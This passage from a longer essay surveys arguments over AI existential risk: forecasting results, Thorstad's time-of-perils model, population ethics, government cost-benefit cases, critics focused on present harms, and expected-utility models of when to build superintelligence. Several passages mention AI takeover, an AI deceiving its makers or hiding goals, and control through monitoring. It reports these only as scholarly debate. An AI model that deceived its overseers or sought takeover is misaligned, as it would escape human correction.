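| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Experts did worse on some other subjects. They expected a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change or that current trends would continue.

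In 2026 the institute said that recent test results suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating AI progress. This is evidence against confident claims that powerful AI is far away, but much weaker evidence about extinction. The sceptics in the 2023 project already gave a 90% chance of very powerful AI by 2100. If they became certain of it and changed nothing else, their estimate of catastrophe would rise only from 0.12% to about 0.13%.

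Faster progress would matter more to them if it also brought the dangers forward. If everything they expected to go wrong by 2200 went wrong by 2100 instead, their estimate of the chance of a bad outcome this century would rise from 7.6% to roughly 20%. But a high score on a mathematics test doesn't show whether an AI would want to kill everyone or be able to, and the two groups disagreed most on those points.

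The tournament's data support this caution. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

### Friends, funders and careers

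People often attribute the other side's views to social and financial ties. On this account, worried people chose a field full of worried people, copy its leading figures, and depend on its donors, while sceptics may work for companies that profit from AI. The studies offer some evidence on each of these claims, but its quality varies.

Self-selection affects who takes part in the debate. In Field's survey, safety researchers strongly disagreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, while other academics averaged 3.27. This gap could arise because worried people go into safety research or because doing the research makes people worried. Distinguishing these explanations would require asking people for their estimates before they enter the field and again several years later.

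The best evidence for deference comes from the table of events that would change people's minds, where the most informative question due by 2030 for each group was whether people like themselves would change their views. Of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers, seven said their own views would not change if those researchers became less worried. One explained that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me".

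This could be a reasonable response to evidence, since people whose judgement you trust have probably learned something important if they change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this explanation is more likely than social pressure, though they couldn't separate the two. Participants were also only predicting their reactions, and may behave differently in practice. More directly, Karnofsky and Carlsmith both acknowledged that the people around them had probably influenced their views.

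There is much less evidence that funding affects the estimates. Open Philanthropy paid for the 2023 project, and its staff recommended many of the worried participants. A funder that already considered AI dangerous therefore had some influence over who represented that side. This doesn't show that funding changed anyone's estimate, and the project also paid the sceptics for their time.

Professional interest doesn't explain the data well. If people in industry played down the danger to protect their careers, they should be much more sceptical than academics. In Field's survey, they were only slightly more likely to call the risks overstated (averaging 3.57 compared with 3.27), and they were less likely to say that safety work wastes time. However, the survey included few people from industry, and a survey like this can't rule out that a salary influences a particular person's views. A better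 test would track whether people's estimates change when they change jobs or funders.

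## Does a serious risk from AI come before every other cause?

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad says that a 20% chance of humanity destroying itself this century doesn't necessarily make prevention the top priority. He argues that a high estimate of the danger often makes reducing it less valuable, because a species that faces such odds every century won't last long even if it survives this one.

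### Thorstad's model

Thorstad borrows a simple model from Ord. Each century of human life has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. Someone then cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, with no effect on later centuries. Three lines give the value of doing so:

1. Before the cut, the future is worth *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.
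2. If humanity were certain to get through this century, the future would be worth *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* = *v*/*r*.
3. The cut raises the chance of getting through this century by *f* × *r*, so it adds *f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*.

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high *r* is. A higher *r* means more risk to remove but less future to save, and the two effects balance exactly. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Even removing it altogether is worth only one century.

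A constant risk of 20% per century works like a discount rate of about 0.2% a year. Even that low rate reduces the value of an endless future to that of four centuries.

The billion-dollar programme from the first section cuts the risk from 10% to 9.99%, so *f* is 0.001. If 8 billion people live through each century and the risk stays at 10%, the programme saves 8 million lives in expectation, at $125 each. That is ten times the number of living people it saves, but far fewer than the 10¹² lives we got by counting 10¹⁶ future people. A malaria charity that saves a life for $5,000 would be the better choice if the estimate of 8 million were more than 40 times too high.

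Thorstad then tries assumptions more favorable to his opponents. Later centuries might be worth more than this one, for instance because more people will be alive. If settlers spread through space in every direction at a steady speed, the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time, and the value of a century might grow with it. The table shows what a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth, measured in centuries like the present one.

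| Value of the *n*th century from now | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *v* | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| *n* × *v* | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| *n*² × *v* | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| *n*³ × *v* | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

If value grows quickly, reducing the risk can be enormously valuable, but mostly on the assumption that the risk is low. Thorstad also doubts that value will grow that quickly, because demographers expect the population to shrink eventually and a wave of space settlement would have to begin soon to make much difference.

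Supposing that we can make every future century safer at once doesn't help much. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth in every century is worth about half a century, while cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries.

### The time of perils

Most people who put existential risk first don't expect the risk to stay constant. Ord told the Los Angeles Review of Books that he believed this was the most dangerous period humanity would ever encounter. This view is the time-of-perils hypothesis, which Thorstad and Chappell argued about. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan.

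Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in each later one. If humanity survives this century, its expected total is 1,000 centuries, counting this one. A 10% cut in this century's risk, from 20% to 18%, raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, so it is worth 0.02 × 1,000*v* = 20*v*. If the risk stayed at 20% forever, the same cut would be worth 0.1*v*.

The answer depends on how long the dangerous period lasts and how far the risk falls afterwards. In this table, the risk is 20% per century until the period ends, and the figures again show how many centuries a 10% cut in risk is worth. The figures for periods of two centuries or more come from Thorstad's paper, and those for one century come from his formula.

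| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |

Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, she should do a lot to protect herself, because she has a 64% chance of a long life afterwards. If it lasts a year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does on the first day, and might as well enjoy herself.

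A donor doesn't have to be sure that the risk will fall. Chappell used a 1% chance in the dispute described earlier, but the value of that chance depends on how safe humanity becomes. If there is a 1% chance that the risk drops from 20% to 0.1% per century after this one, and otherwise it never drops, a 10% cut is worth only 0.3*v*. If there is a 1% chance that it drops to one in 10 million per century, the cut is worth about 2,000*v*. Bostrom's billion-year future is likely only if the risk is about that low, so anyone who relies on his 10¹⁶ lives is assuming that humanity will become extremely safe and stay so for about a billion years.

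Thorstad examines three reasons for expecting a steep fall in risk and finds all of them too weak. One is that humanity will grow wiser, as Sagan and Ord hoped. Ord treats humanity as a young person who may acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad objects that Ord gives little detail about how this would happen or how much it would help. Unity might not help enough. If a country with 5% of the world's people joined a single world government, that government would care about 20 times as many people as the country's own government did. Safety might then be 20 times as important to it, but cutting risk from 20% to 0.1% is a 200-fold reduction. Patience has limits too, because voters may reject a government much more patient than they are.

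In 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, argued that a sensible society moves workers and scientists into safety as it gets richer, because extra consumption adds less to people's lives and they have more to lose in a disaster. In his economic model, the risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero, much as pollution can rise and then fall as a country develops.

Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils. But in Aschenbrenner's model consumption causes the risk, whereas people worried about AI and engineered viruses blame new technology. Safety research can also create new dangers. A country that learned to deflect asteroids away from the Earth could deflect them towards it, and Ord thinks developing this ability now would be a mistake. Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that society spends the best possible amount on safety, but in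 practice each country would like the others to pay.

Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the existential risk from natural causes over the next century at only one in 10,000, compared with one in six for all risks combined. A superintelligence that had conquered the Earth probably wouldn't leave a colony on Mars alone, and terrorists who could infect everyone on Earth could probably send the virus there too. Colonies around distant stars might be safer, but they are probably many thousands of years away.

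Thorstad leaves out the possibility that AI itself will end the time of perils, saying it raises too many questions for one paper. Yet for people worried about AI, this is probably the most important reason to expect the perils to end. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Time of perils* quotes a list of reasons Shulman gave in 2022. He thought AI that shared human goals could block threats from AI that didn't, and that AI police could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. He also expected the world to keep changing until it reached a stable state, then stay there.

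AI could plausibly reduce risk by the factor of hundreds or thousands that the argument needs. It could watch for dangerous projects everywhere at once and pass on its goals to its successors without the changes of mind that each human generation brings. But it would have to keep those goals for an immense time and have no rival strong enough to overthrow it. People would also have to give it, or whoever controlled it, lasting power over everyone else, which someone might use to make a tyranny permanent.

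This reason should appeal most to people who are most alarmed about AI. Anyone who thinks a superintelligence could defeat all of humanity can hardly deny that a well-behaved one could protect it. Thorstad's result is therefore more troubling for someone who mainly fears engineered pandemics and expects AI to remain an ordinary tool.

### Do future people count as much as present ones?

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that a future life is worth as much as a present one, a view many people don't share. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everybody. He thought the second would be many times worse, because it would also prevent all the generations that might have followed.

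Population ethics is the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. On the total view, which Bostrom's calculation assumes, an outcome is better if it contains more well-being in total, whether that comes from improving lives or from adding them. Jan Narveson gave the opposing view its slogan in 1973, writing that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

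Neutrality is harder to defend than it sounds. Nearly everyone agrees that it would be wrong to create a child who was certain to experience only agony, so a possible person's suffering seems to count. Defenders of neutrality then need to explain why a possible person's happiness shouldn't. Neutrality also has trouble with policies that affect the distant future. If a government uses up the country's resources, different couples will meet and have different children than under a more careful policy, and in two centuries everyone alive will be someone who wouldn't otherwise have existed. If their lives are poor but still worth living, the policy has made no particular person worse off, yet most people think the government has done something wrong.

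The total view also has an implication that is hard to accept, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Suppose 10 billion people have wonderful lives, each with a well-being of 100, for a total of 1 trillion. Two trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, each with a well-being of 1, would have a total of 2 trillion, so the total view ranks their world as better. For decades, philosophers have looked for theories that avoid all of these results, and some have proved that no theory can satisfy every condition that seems obvious.

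Public opinion is also unsettled. Shulman and Thornley discuss two surveys in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. In one, people tended to judge that creating happy people is good. In the other, 23% considered extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than today's.

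A donor who gives future people only a little weight will usually still agree with Bostrom. If each of 10¹⁶ future lives counts for a thousandth of a present one, they still outweigh the 8 billion people alive today by more than a thousand to one. The weight matters more if Thorstad is right about the length of the future. With a constant 10% risk per century, the billion-dollar programme saves 800,000 living people and 7.2 million future ones. If the future ones count for a tenth as much, the total is the equivalent of about 1.5 million present lives, at roughly $660 each.

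People who value the far future may also disagree about how to help it. The discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad's earlier version of his argument, mentions models by the economist Maya Eden in which population growth has lasting benefits. In some of these models, raising children or investing in the economy now could be so valuable that work on existential risk looks much less important.

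### Would the future be good enough?

The philosopher William MacAskill, who helped found effective altruism, thinks humanity will probably survive but will waste most of its potential. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) separates "Surviving", the chance of avoiding a near-term catastrophe, from "Flourishing", how good the future will be if we survive. He measures Flourishing as a share of the best future we could feasibly reach.

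He illustrates this with an 80% chance of survival and a future that is 10% as good as it could be:

- Making survival certain adds 0.20 × 0.10 = 2% of the value of the best feasible future.
- Making any surviving future as good as possible adds 0.80 × 0.90 = 72%.

If the chance of survival is 80% and Flourishing is at 10%, raising Flourishing to 100% would do 36 times as much good as removing every risk to survival. Raising it to just 12.5% would do as much good as removing every such risk. MacAskill adds that a world that only just escapes disaster is probably badly run, so the futures that safety work rescues may be worse than average.

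His examples of useful work include preventing a small group of people from seizing power, giving AI good values as well as making it obedient, and deciding who may settle space or what rights digital minds should have. He thinks the wider world neglects such work because most people have selfish reasons to prevent a catastrophe but little reason to care whether a pleasant distant future could have been much better.

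These figures measure how much there is to gain, not how much a donor can change. On MacAskill's numbers, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth the same as raising Flourishing from 10% to 10.125%. But it is hard to say what would improve the quality of the whole future by even that small amount, or how anyone would know. MacAskill regards this as the best objection to his view and claims only that the two kinds of work are "in the same ballpark".

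In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Guive Assadi developed this into the argument against Bostrom's maxipok rule described in the first section. That section gave one reason to expect futures to be either excellent or almost worthless. Another is that some way of using matter and energy might produce thousands of times as much value as any likely alternative. A civilisation that found and chose it would be wonderful, and the rest would be close to worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this, but note that the future could still fall in between if different groups divided up its resources.

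They also argue that events other than extinction can have permanent effects. The governments or companies that control advanced AI might use it to preserve their institutions indefinitely, and whoever first settles a star system might be able to defend it against all newcomers. They think such lasting arrangements are at least as likely this century as extinction.

Readers raised several objections to the forum summary *Against Maxipok*. One reader pointed out that Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, which can be useful even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer. The reader also suspected that most permanent mistakes would reduce the future's value by more than 90%, and so would count as existential catastrophes anyway.

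This objection exposes an ambiguity in MacAskill's 10%. It might mean that every surviving civilisation will reach about a tenth of its potential, or that one in ten will come close to the best future while the other nine achieve almost nothing. In the second case, the nine failures fit Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe, so maxipok always included preventing them. The dispute still matters in practice, because anyone who takes "existential risk" to mean only extinction will overlook work on dictatorship or the rights of digital minds.

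Another reader thought maxipok was easier to agree on, because the United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world but are much less likely to agree on which values should shape it afterwards.

### When survival could be bad

MacAskill mostly discusses how to make a good future better. The founders of the Foundational Research Institute worried that the future might contain enough suffering to be worse than no future at all.

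Whether survival is good depends on how one weighs happiness against suffering. Suppose there is a 95% chance of a happy future worth 100 and a 5% chance of an equally large, miserable one worth −100. The expected value is 95 − 5 = 90. Someone who thinks suffering matters 20 times as much as happiness would get 95 − 100 = −5 and see no benefit in making survival more likely.

One participant in the Effective Altruism Forum's *Discussion Thread* on this choice argued that most people already want humanity to continue, so altruists should focus on preventing a future full of suffering. Another expected the future to be good on the whole but wasn't confident, because the historical record is mixed.

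A reader of *Against Maxipok* replied that huge numbers of miserable lives are unlikely, since people whose lives were worse than nothing could choose to end them. The reader made an exception for suffering that someone creates to threaten others. But the argument works only if the victims have that choice. Farm animals don't, and neither would a conscious program whose owner decided when to switch it off.

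Limiting how good the future can be is one way to refuse Pascal's mugger, but it makes this problem worse if there is no matching limit on how bad the future can be. MacAskill and Assadi consider a view on which a happy civilisation in one solar system is already close to the upper limit. About 10²² star systems are within reach, and suffering in all of them would be roughly 10²² times as bad as that civilisation is good. Even a tiny chance of such a future would then outweigh everything good about survival. They take this as a reason to distrust the view rather than to welcome extinction.

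People who give priority to reducing suffering can still support much of the work on AI safety. A virus that killed everyone would end human suffering along with human happiness, but an AI that replaced us might create other conscious beings and treat them badly. They therefore care as much about how an AI would behave after a takeover as about whether the takeover happens.

### The case that needs no far future

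Shulman and Thornley avoid all these disputes by asking what the United States should spend to protect its own citizens. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine Ord's estimates for the next hundred years (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war) into a risk of 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade. On these figures, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

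Shulman and Thornley list measures against all three dangers, including better protective equipment, vaccine research, monitoring of waterways for new diseases, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. To judge whether it is worth the cost, they put a price on a life, as American agencies routinely do when they evaluate safety rules.

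| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Reduction in the risk of catastrophe | 0.1 percentage points |
| Chance that any one person dies if it happens | At least 5/9 |
| American lives saved in expectation, out of 330 million | 181,500 |
| Their value at $7 million each | $1.27 trillion |
| The same after discounting at 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion |
| Part of this that benefits Americans already alive | $517 billion |
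| Cost of the package | $400 billion |

They chose cautious figures for most of these steps. They think it more likely that the package cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points. If it does, and they use the government's main figure of $11.8 million a life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

The weak point is the estimate that the package would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit our present evidence, and to judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This clarifies the claim but provides no evidence for it. To break even on the cautious figures, the package has to remove about 3% of the decade's risk. If the true risk is a tenth of what Ord's figures imply, it has to remove a third, which is a lot to expect from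 measures that nobody has tested against such a disaster.

Shulman and Thornley propose spending up to $10 billion on AI safety and governance, a small part of their total budget, and most of the rest would go to pandemics. On their cautious assumptions, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000, so a government could justify the spending without believing that the risk from AI is high.

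The analysis doesn't put AI first, though. Under it, governments should fund every measure whose benefits exceed its costs, including road safety and clean air. Governments can pay for many such measures at once, but a donor with a fixed sum has to choose. The package costs about $2.2 million for each American life it saves. If lives saved in every country are counted, the cost is about $80,000 a life, or $16,000 if the package cuts the risk by 0.5 points. Malaria nets save a life for about $5,000. So a donor who cares only about people alive today could reasonably want governments to fund the whole package but give her own money to a malaria charity, unless she found a part of the package that saved far more lives per dollar than the average.

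Shulman and Thornley also deliberately stop short of strong longtermism. A government that regarded the loss of future generations as an overwhelming moral disaster would keep increasing its spending long after the extra money stopped benefiting living people. It might raise taxes steeply, cut pensions and medical care, and hold back useful technologies because of very small risks, and voters would vote it out. Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermists shouldn't press for such policies even in private, partly because they ought to respect what their fellow citizens want.

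They think longtermists would lose little by this restraint, because the cheapest and most effective measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and later ones add less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered virus escapes and spreads, and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance and early detection would halve the second. Whichever measure a government adopts first cuts the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, and the other then cuts it by only 0.25. The argument is persuasive if cheap measures work well. But if the only real protection against a disaster were extremely expensive, a government serving present voters would want a very different policy from one serving all future generations.

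A bunker where a few thousand people could survive and later rebuild civilisation, for example, would save hardly anyone now alive, so it fails the ordinary test. But governments sometimes count what citizens will pay for moral reasons, as when they pay to preserve a wilderness they never expect to visit. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for humanity's long-term survival, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should influence policy through this willingness to pay, which they can try to raise by persuading the public to care more.

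Ord objected that longtermism needn't lead to extreme sacrifices. He thinks many ordinary moral views, including ones that stress what we owe to past generations, already treat it as especially terrible for one generation to end human history. A practical doubt is that cost-benefit analysis may persuade civil servants but bores or repels many of the voters who elect their bosses.

### Critics who put present harms first

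Some of the fiercest opponents think that talk of extinction distracts from the damage AI companies are already doing. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make the most sweeping version of this argument in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

Gebru and Torres argue that a company can test a bridge or a medical device because it knows what the product is for and what conditions it must withstand. Nobody can do this for a system that is supposed to do everything, so they consider "safe AGI" a contradiction in practice. They think so many researchers treat AGI as an obvious goal because the seven movements promise a utopia of enhanced people and space colonies, and they trace these ideas to twentieth-century eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley,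 for example, popularised the word "transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society.

Gebru and Torres argue that the same prejudices survive in the movement to build AGI, and that poorer and marginalised people are harmed by it. Companies train their systems on artists' and writers' work without permission, hire badly paid workers to filter disturbing material, and release products that repeat racist stereotypes. Power collects in a few firms, which can then present themselves as humanity's protectors, making it harder to hold them responsible for what they are doing now. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for specific tasks instead of AGI.

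In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) attributes bold predictions about AI partly to vague theoretical concepts and partly to the temptation to profit from the economic and political turmoil around the technology.

We can't tell from the history whether AI is dangerous. An idea can be true even if it grew out of ugly ones, and scientists such as Hinton became worried through their own work on neural networks. But Gebru and Torres's point about testing doesn't depend on the history, and people who fear extinction have good reason to agree with it. Yudkowsky also thinks nobody can make an all-purpose superintelligence safe with present methods. The charge that existential-risk circles helped start the AI race has some support too, since Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

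In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. Factory owners needed about forty years to get much benefit from electric motors, because they had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes can kill people. They cite a widely used program for predicting sepsis that missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals tried it.

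They distinguish what an AI can do from the power people give it. They think companies and governments can keep control through audits, monitoring, limited permissions and the precautions that engineers use for other unreliable components. They think priority should go to harms such as accidents, discrimination, job losses, mass surveillance and the concentration of wealth, because we have evidence that these harms happen and know something about how to reduce them.

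Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that preparing for superintelligence could make ordinary harms worse. If governments allow only a few companies to build advanced AI, those companies gain more power, and everyone depends on the same few systems. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient to misuse from any source, for instance by improving cyber-defences.

Their forecast fits the economic figures so far, which show no explosion in growth. It is less reassuring about the AI that AI companies use themselves, since they don't have to wait for hospitals or factories to change before automating their own research. If Davidson is right that research will speed up before the wider economy does, slow adoption elsewhere will protect people less than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

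Many people who work on existential risk reply that the two agendas don't compete. Rules that make companies test their systems, report accidents and protect whistleblowers would help against both biased software and an AI that deceives its makers. Research on why a system gave a particular answer is useful both to a rejected loan applicant and to someone checking an AI for hidden goals.

Some evidence suggests the public can worry about both catastrophic and immediate harms from AI. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed people news headlines about AI in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which remained their greater worry throughout. This counts against the idea that frightening stories distract the public from immediate harms. The experiments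 did not measure how years of such stories affect legislators' time or researchers' careers.

Causes compete more clearly for money. Thorstad writes in *High risk, low reward* that longtermism has drawn donations away from global health and poverty. When a foundation divides a fixed budget, money granted to AI safety can't go to another cause. The effect on government budgets has probably been slight, because the sums were so small. Ord complained in 2020 that the world spent more on ice cream than on preventing its own destruction, and estimated that it spent between $10 million and $50 million a year on reducing existential risk from AI.

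The two sides' aims conflict on some policies. Someone who fears that terrorists or a runaway AI could kill billions may want to stop companies from publishing their most powerful models for anyone to download. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose such limits, partly because outside researchers would lose the means to find and fix problems.

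## Does expected utility favour speeding AI up, slowing it down or stopping it?

Whether companies should build more powerful AI models, and how soon, is a much bigger question than whether they may publish them. People who calculate expected utility have variously concluded that AI development should speed up, slow down or stop. They disagree mainly about which people to count, what benefits to expect from AI, and how much safer AI would become if everyone waited.

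### What a year's delay costs

About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the 8 billion now alive. Suppose AI will prevent nearly all of those deaths if it goes well, by curing disease and ageing, and will kill everyone if it goes badly. If only living people count, a year's delay means 60 million more deaths. To make up for them, the delay has to cut the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points, because 8 billion × 0.0075 = 60 million.

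The exact figure is slightly lower, since people who die during the delay lose only the chance that AI would have saved them. If the risk is 10%, that chance is 90%, and the delay breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.68 percentage points.

Counting 10¹⁶ future lives as well lowers the break-even point to six in a billion. A delay that cuts the risk from 10% to 9.9% would then save 10¹³ lives in expectation, far more than the 54 million lost during the delay. If only living people count, the same delay would save just 8 million lives in expectation, so it would do more harm than good. A delay that cuts the risk from 10% to 9% would be worthwhile on either view.

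The calculation for living people holds even if AI's cures spread slowly. If they took ten years to reach the whole world, a year's delay would still make them arrive a year later. But the result depends on what share of deaths AI eventually prevents. If AI could never prevent more than a fifth of them, the break-even point would fall to about 0.15 percentage points.

People who count future generations also have a reason to hurry if other dangers threaten humanity in the meantime. Ord's estimates put the existential risk from everything except AI at roughly 7% over a century, or about 0.07% a year. If a well-behaved AI would remove those dangers, a year's delay has to cut the risk from AI by about 0.07 percentage points to be worthwhile. That is over 100,000 times six in a billion, and about a tenth of the figure for living people.

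Binder (2021) weighed these dangers against each other in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* and was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent from AI. He also found that selfish people who want to live longer should accept even more risk. Giving them better safety techniques might therefore make things worse by tempting them to launch a dangerous AI sooner.

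### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom remarked in 2003 that people now alive have a reason to want advanced technology before they die of old age. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) works out what follows if only those people count. He compares building superintelligence to heart surgery that might kill a patient who would die of the disease without it.

He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Let *x* be the chance that launching it kills everybody immediately. Launching it raises life expectancy if:

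(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below 97%. If AI extended the average to only 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

One reader objected that the same sum would justify a deal in which 97% of people certainly die and the rest live for 1,400 years. It would, because the average is 42 years. A reply defended the sum as a test of whether life expectancy rises, though a rise doesn't make the risk acceptable.

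Bostrom then asks how long people should wait while researchers make AI safer. Let *p* be the risk of launching now, *r* the rate at which that risk shrinks, *m*₀ the yearly death rate today and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch. Life expectancy is highest if the launch comes after this many years, or at once if the result is negative:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, *r* is 0.105. The death rates are 1/40 and 1/1,400, so the best wait is about eight months. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these results:

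| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now: 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If safety improves very quickly, people don't need to wait long. If it hardly improves, they usually gain too little by waiting.

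Bostrom's assumed death rate overstates the harm of waiting. A constant annual rate of 1 in 40 gives the right average remaining lifespan, but it implies about 200 million deaths in the first year, over three times the real number. The true rate for people now alive starts near 0.75% and rises as they age. If the risk is 10% and falls by a tenth each year, his formula favours launching at once, while today's death rate would justify waiting about four years.

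He also tries other assumptions about what people value. In the case where the best wait was eight months, caring 3% less about each successive year raises it to 2.6 years. If life after AI is also twice as good, the best choice is to launch at once. If extra years gradually lose value as well, the best wait is about 13 months.

In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that researchers make their fastest progress just after they have a complete system to study. The best plan is then often to build the system quickly and pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also adds safety tests that more dangerous systems fail more often. People then do better if they launch sooner when the system keeps passing and later when it keeps failing than if they fix a date in advance. The plan requires that they can study the system safely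 and are willing to act on bad results. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone could safely study an AI powerful enough to kill everyone.

Bostrom hasn't withdrawn his 2003 argument. He cites it in a footnote as showing that very long delays can be best when future generations count, and leaves that view for later work. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a reply that appears to be his says that, all things considered, he would not endorse the view that only existing people matter, though it might be one part of a more complicated ethics.

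A critic there expected people to quote the surgery comparison as an argument for speed, even though Bostrom says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom read Bostrom's paper as an argument for speed and called its position abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he had a personal interest in longer life, but he feared AI would kill him before he was 65. Another reader welcomed Bostrom's paper because it gave the billions of people now alive more weight than speculation about the next few million years.

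### How much risk is wealth worth?

Bostrom's high limits depend on AI making lives much longer. Economists have also asked how much risk people should take just to become richer.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year people use it, and they can stop at any time. Jones values a year of an average American's life at $250,000, about six times what that person consumes in a year. The risk from another year of AI is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption, while the growth adds 10%.

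As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. If AI carries a 1% risk each year, they should stop it once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals what the growth is worth, 10% of a year's consumption. If the risk is 2% a year, the expected loss is already 12%, so they should never start.

How soon they reach the stopping point depends on how fast extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with the coefficient of relative risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, while at 2, well-being cannot rise above a fixed limit, however much consumption grows.

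| Coefficient | Years of using the AI | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

With a coefficient of 2, if today's well-being is set at 6, the ceiling is 7. Even unlimited wealth would justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction, because a six-in-seven chance of reaching 7 has an expected value of 6, which is today's level.

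This limit doesn't apply to longer life. Jones found that large risks could be worth taking if AI reduced death rates, because people would be risking years of life to gain more of them. For example, if AI raised the average remaining lifespan from 40 years to 80, a person who wanted to maximise their expected lifespan would accept a risk of up to 50%, even without becoming richer.

*‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's work to include pausing while safety improves. In August 2025 Houlden reported a programming error in his results, and his corrected code showed that a pause was best in some cases.

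In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) calculate the largest single risk of extinction that a planner acting for humanity should accept. In their main example, the economy grows by 1.75% a year if people stay in charge. If AI takes over, it either kills everyone immediately or makes the economy grow by 30% a year for ever. The planner discounts future well-being by 3% a year.

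The largest acceptable risk is 45% with a coefficient of 1, but only 0.28% with a coefficient of 1.5, which they consider realistic. They conclude that the planner would probably refuse to build such an AI unless it was almost completely safe.

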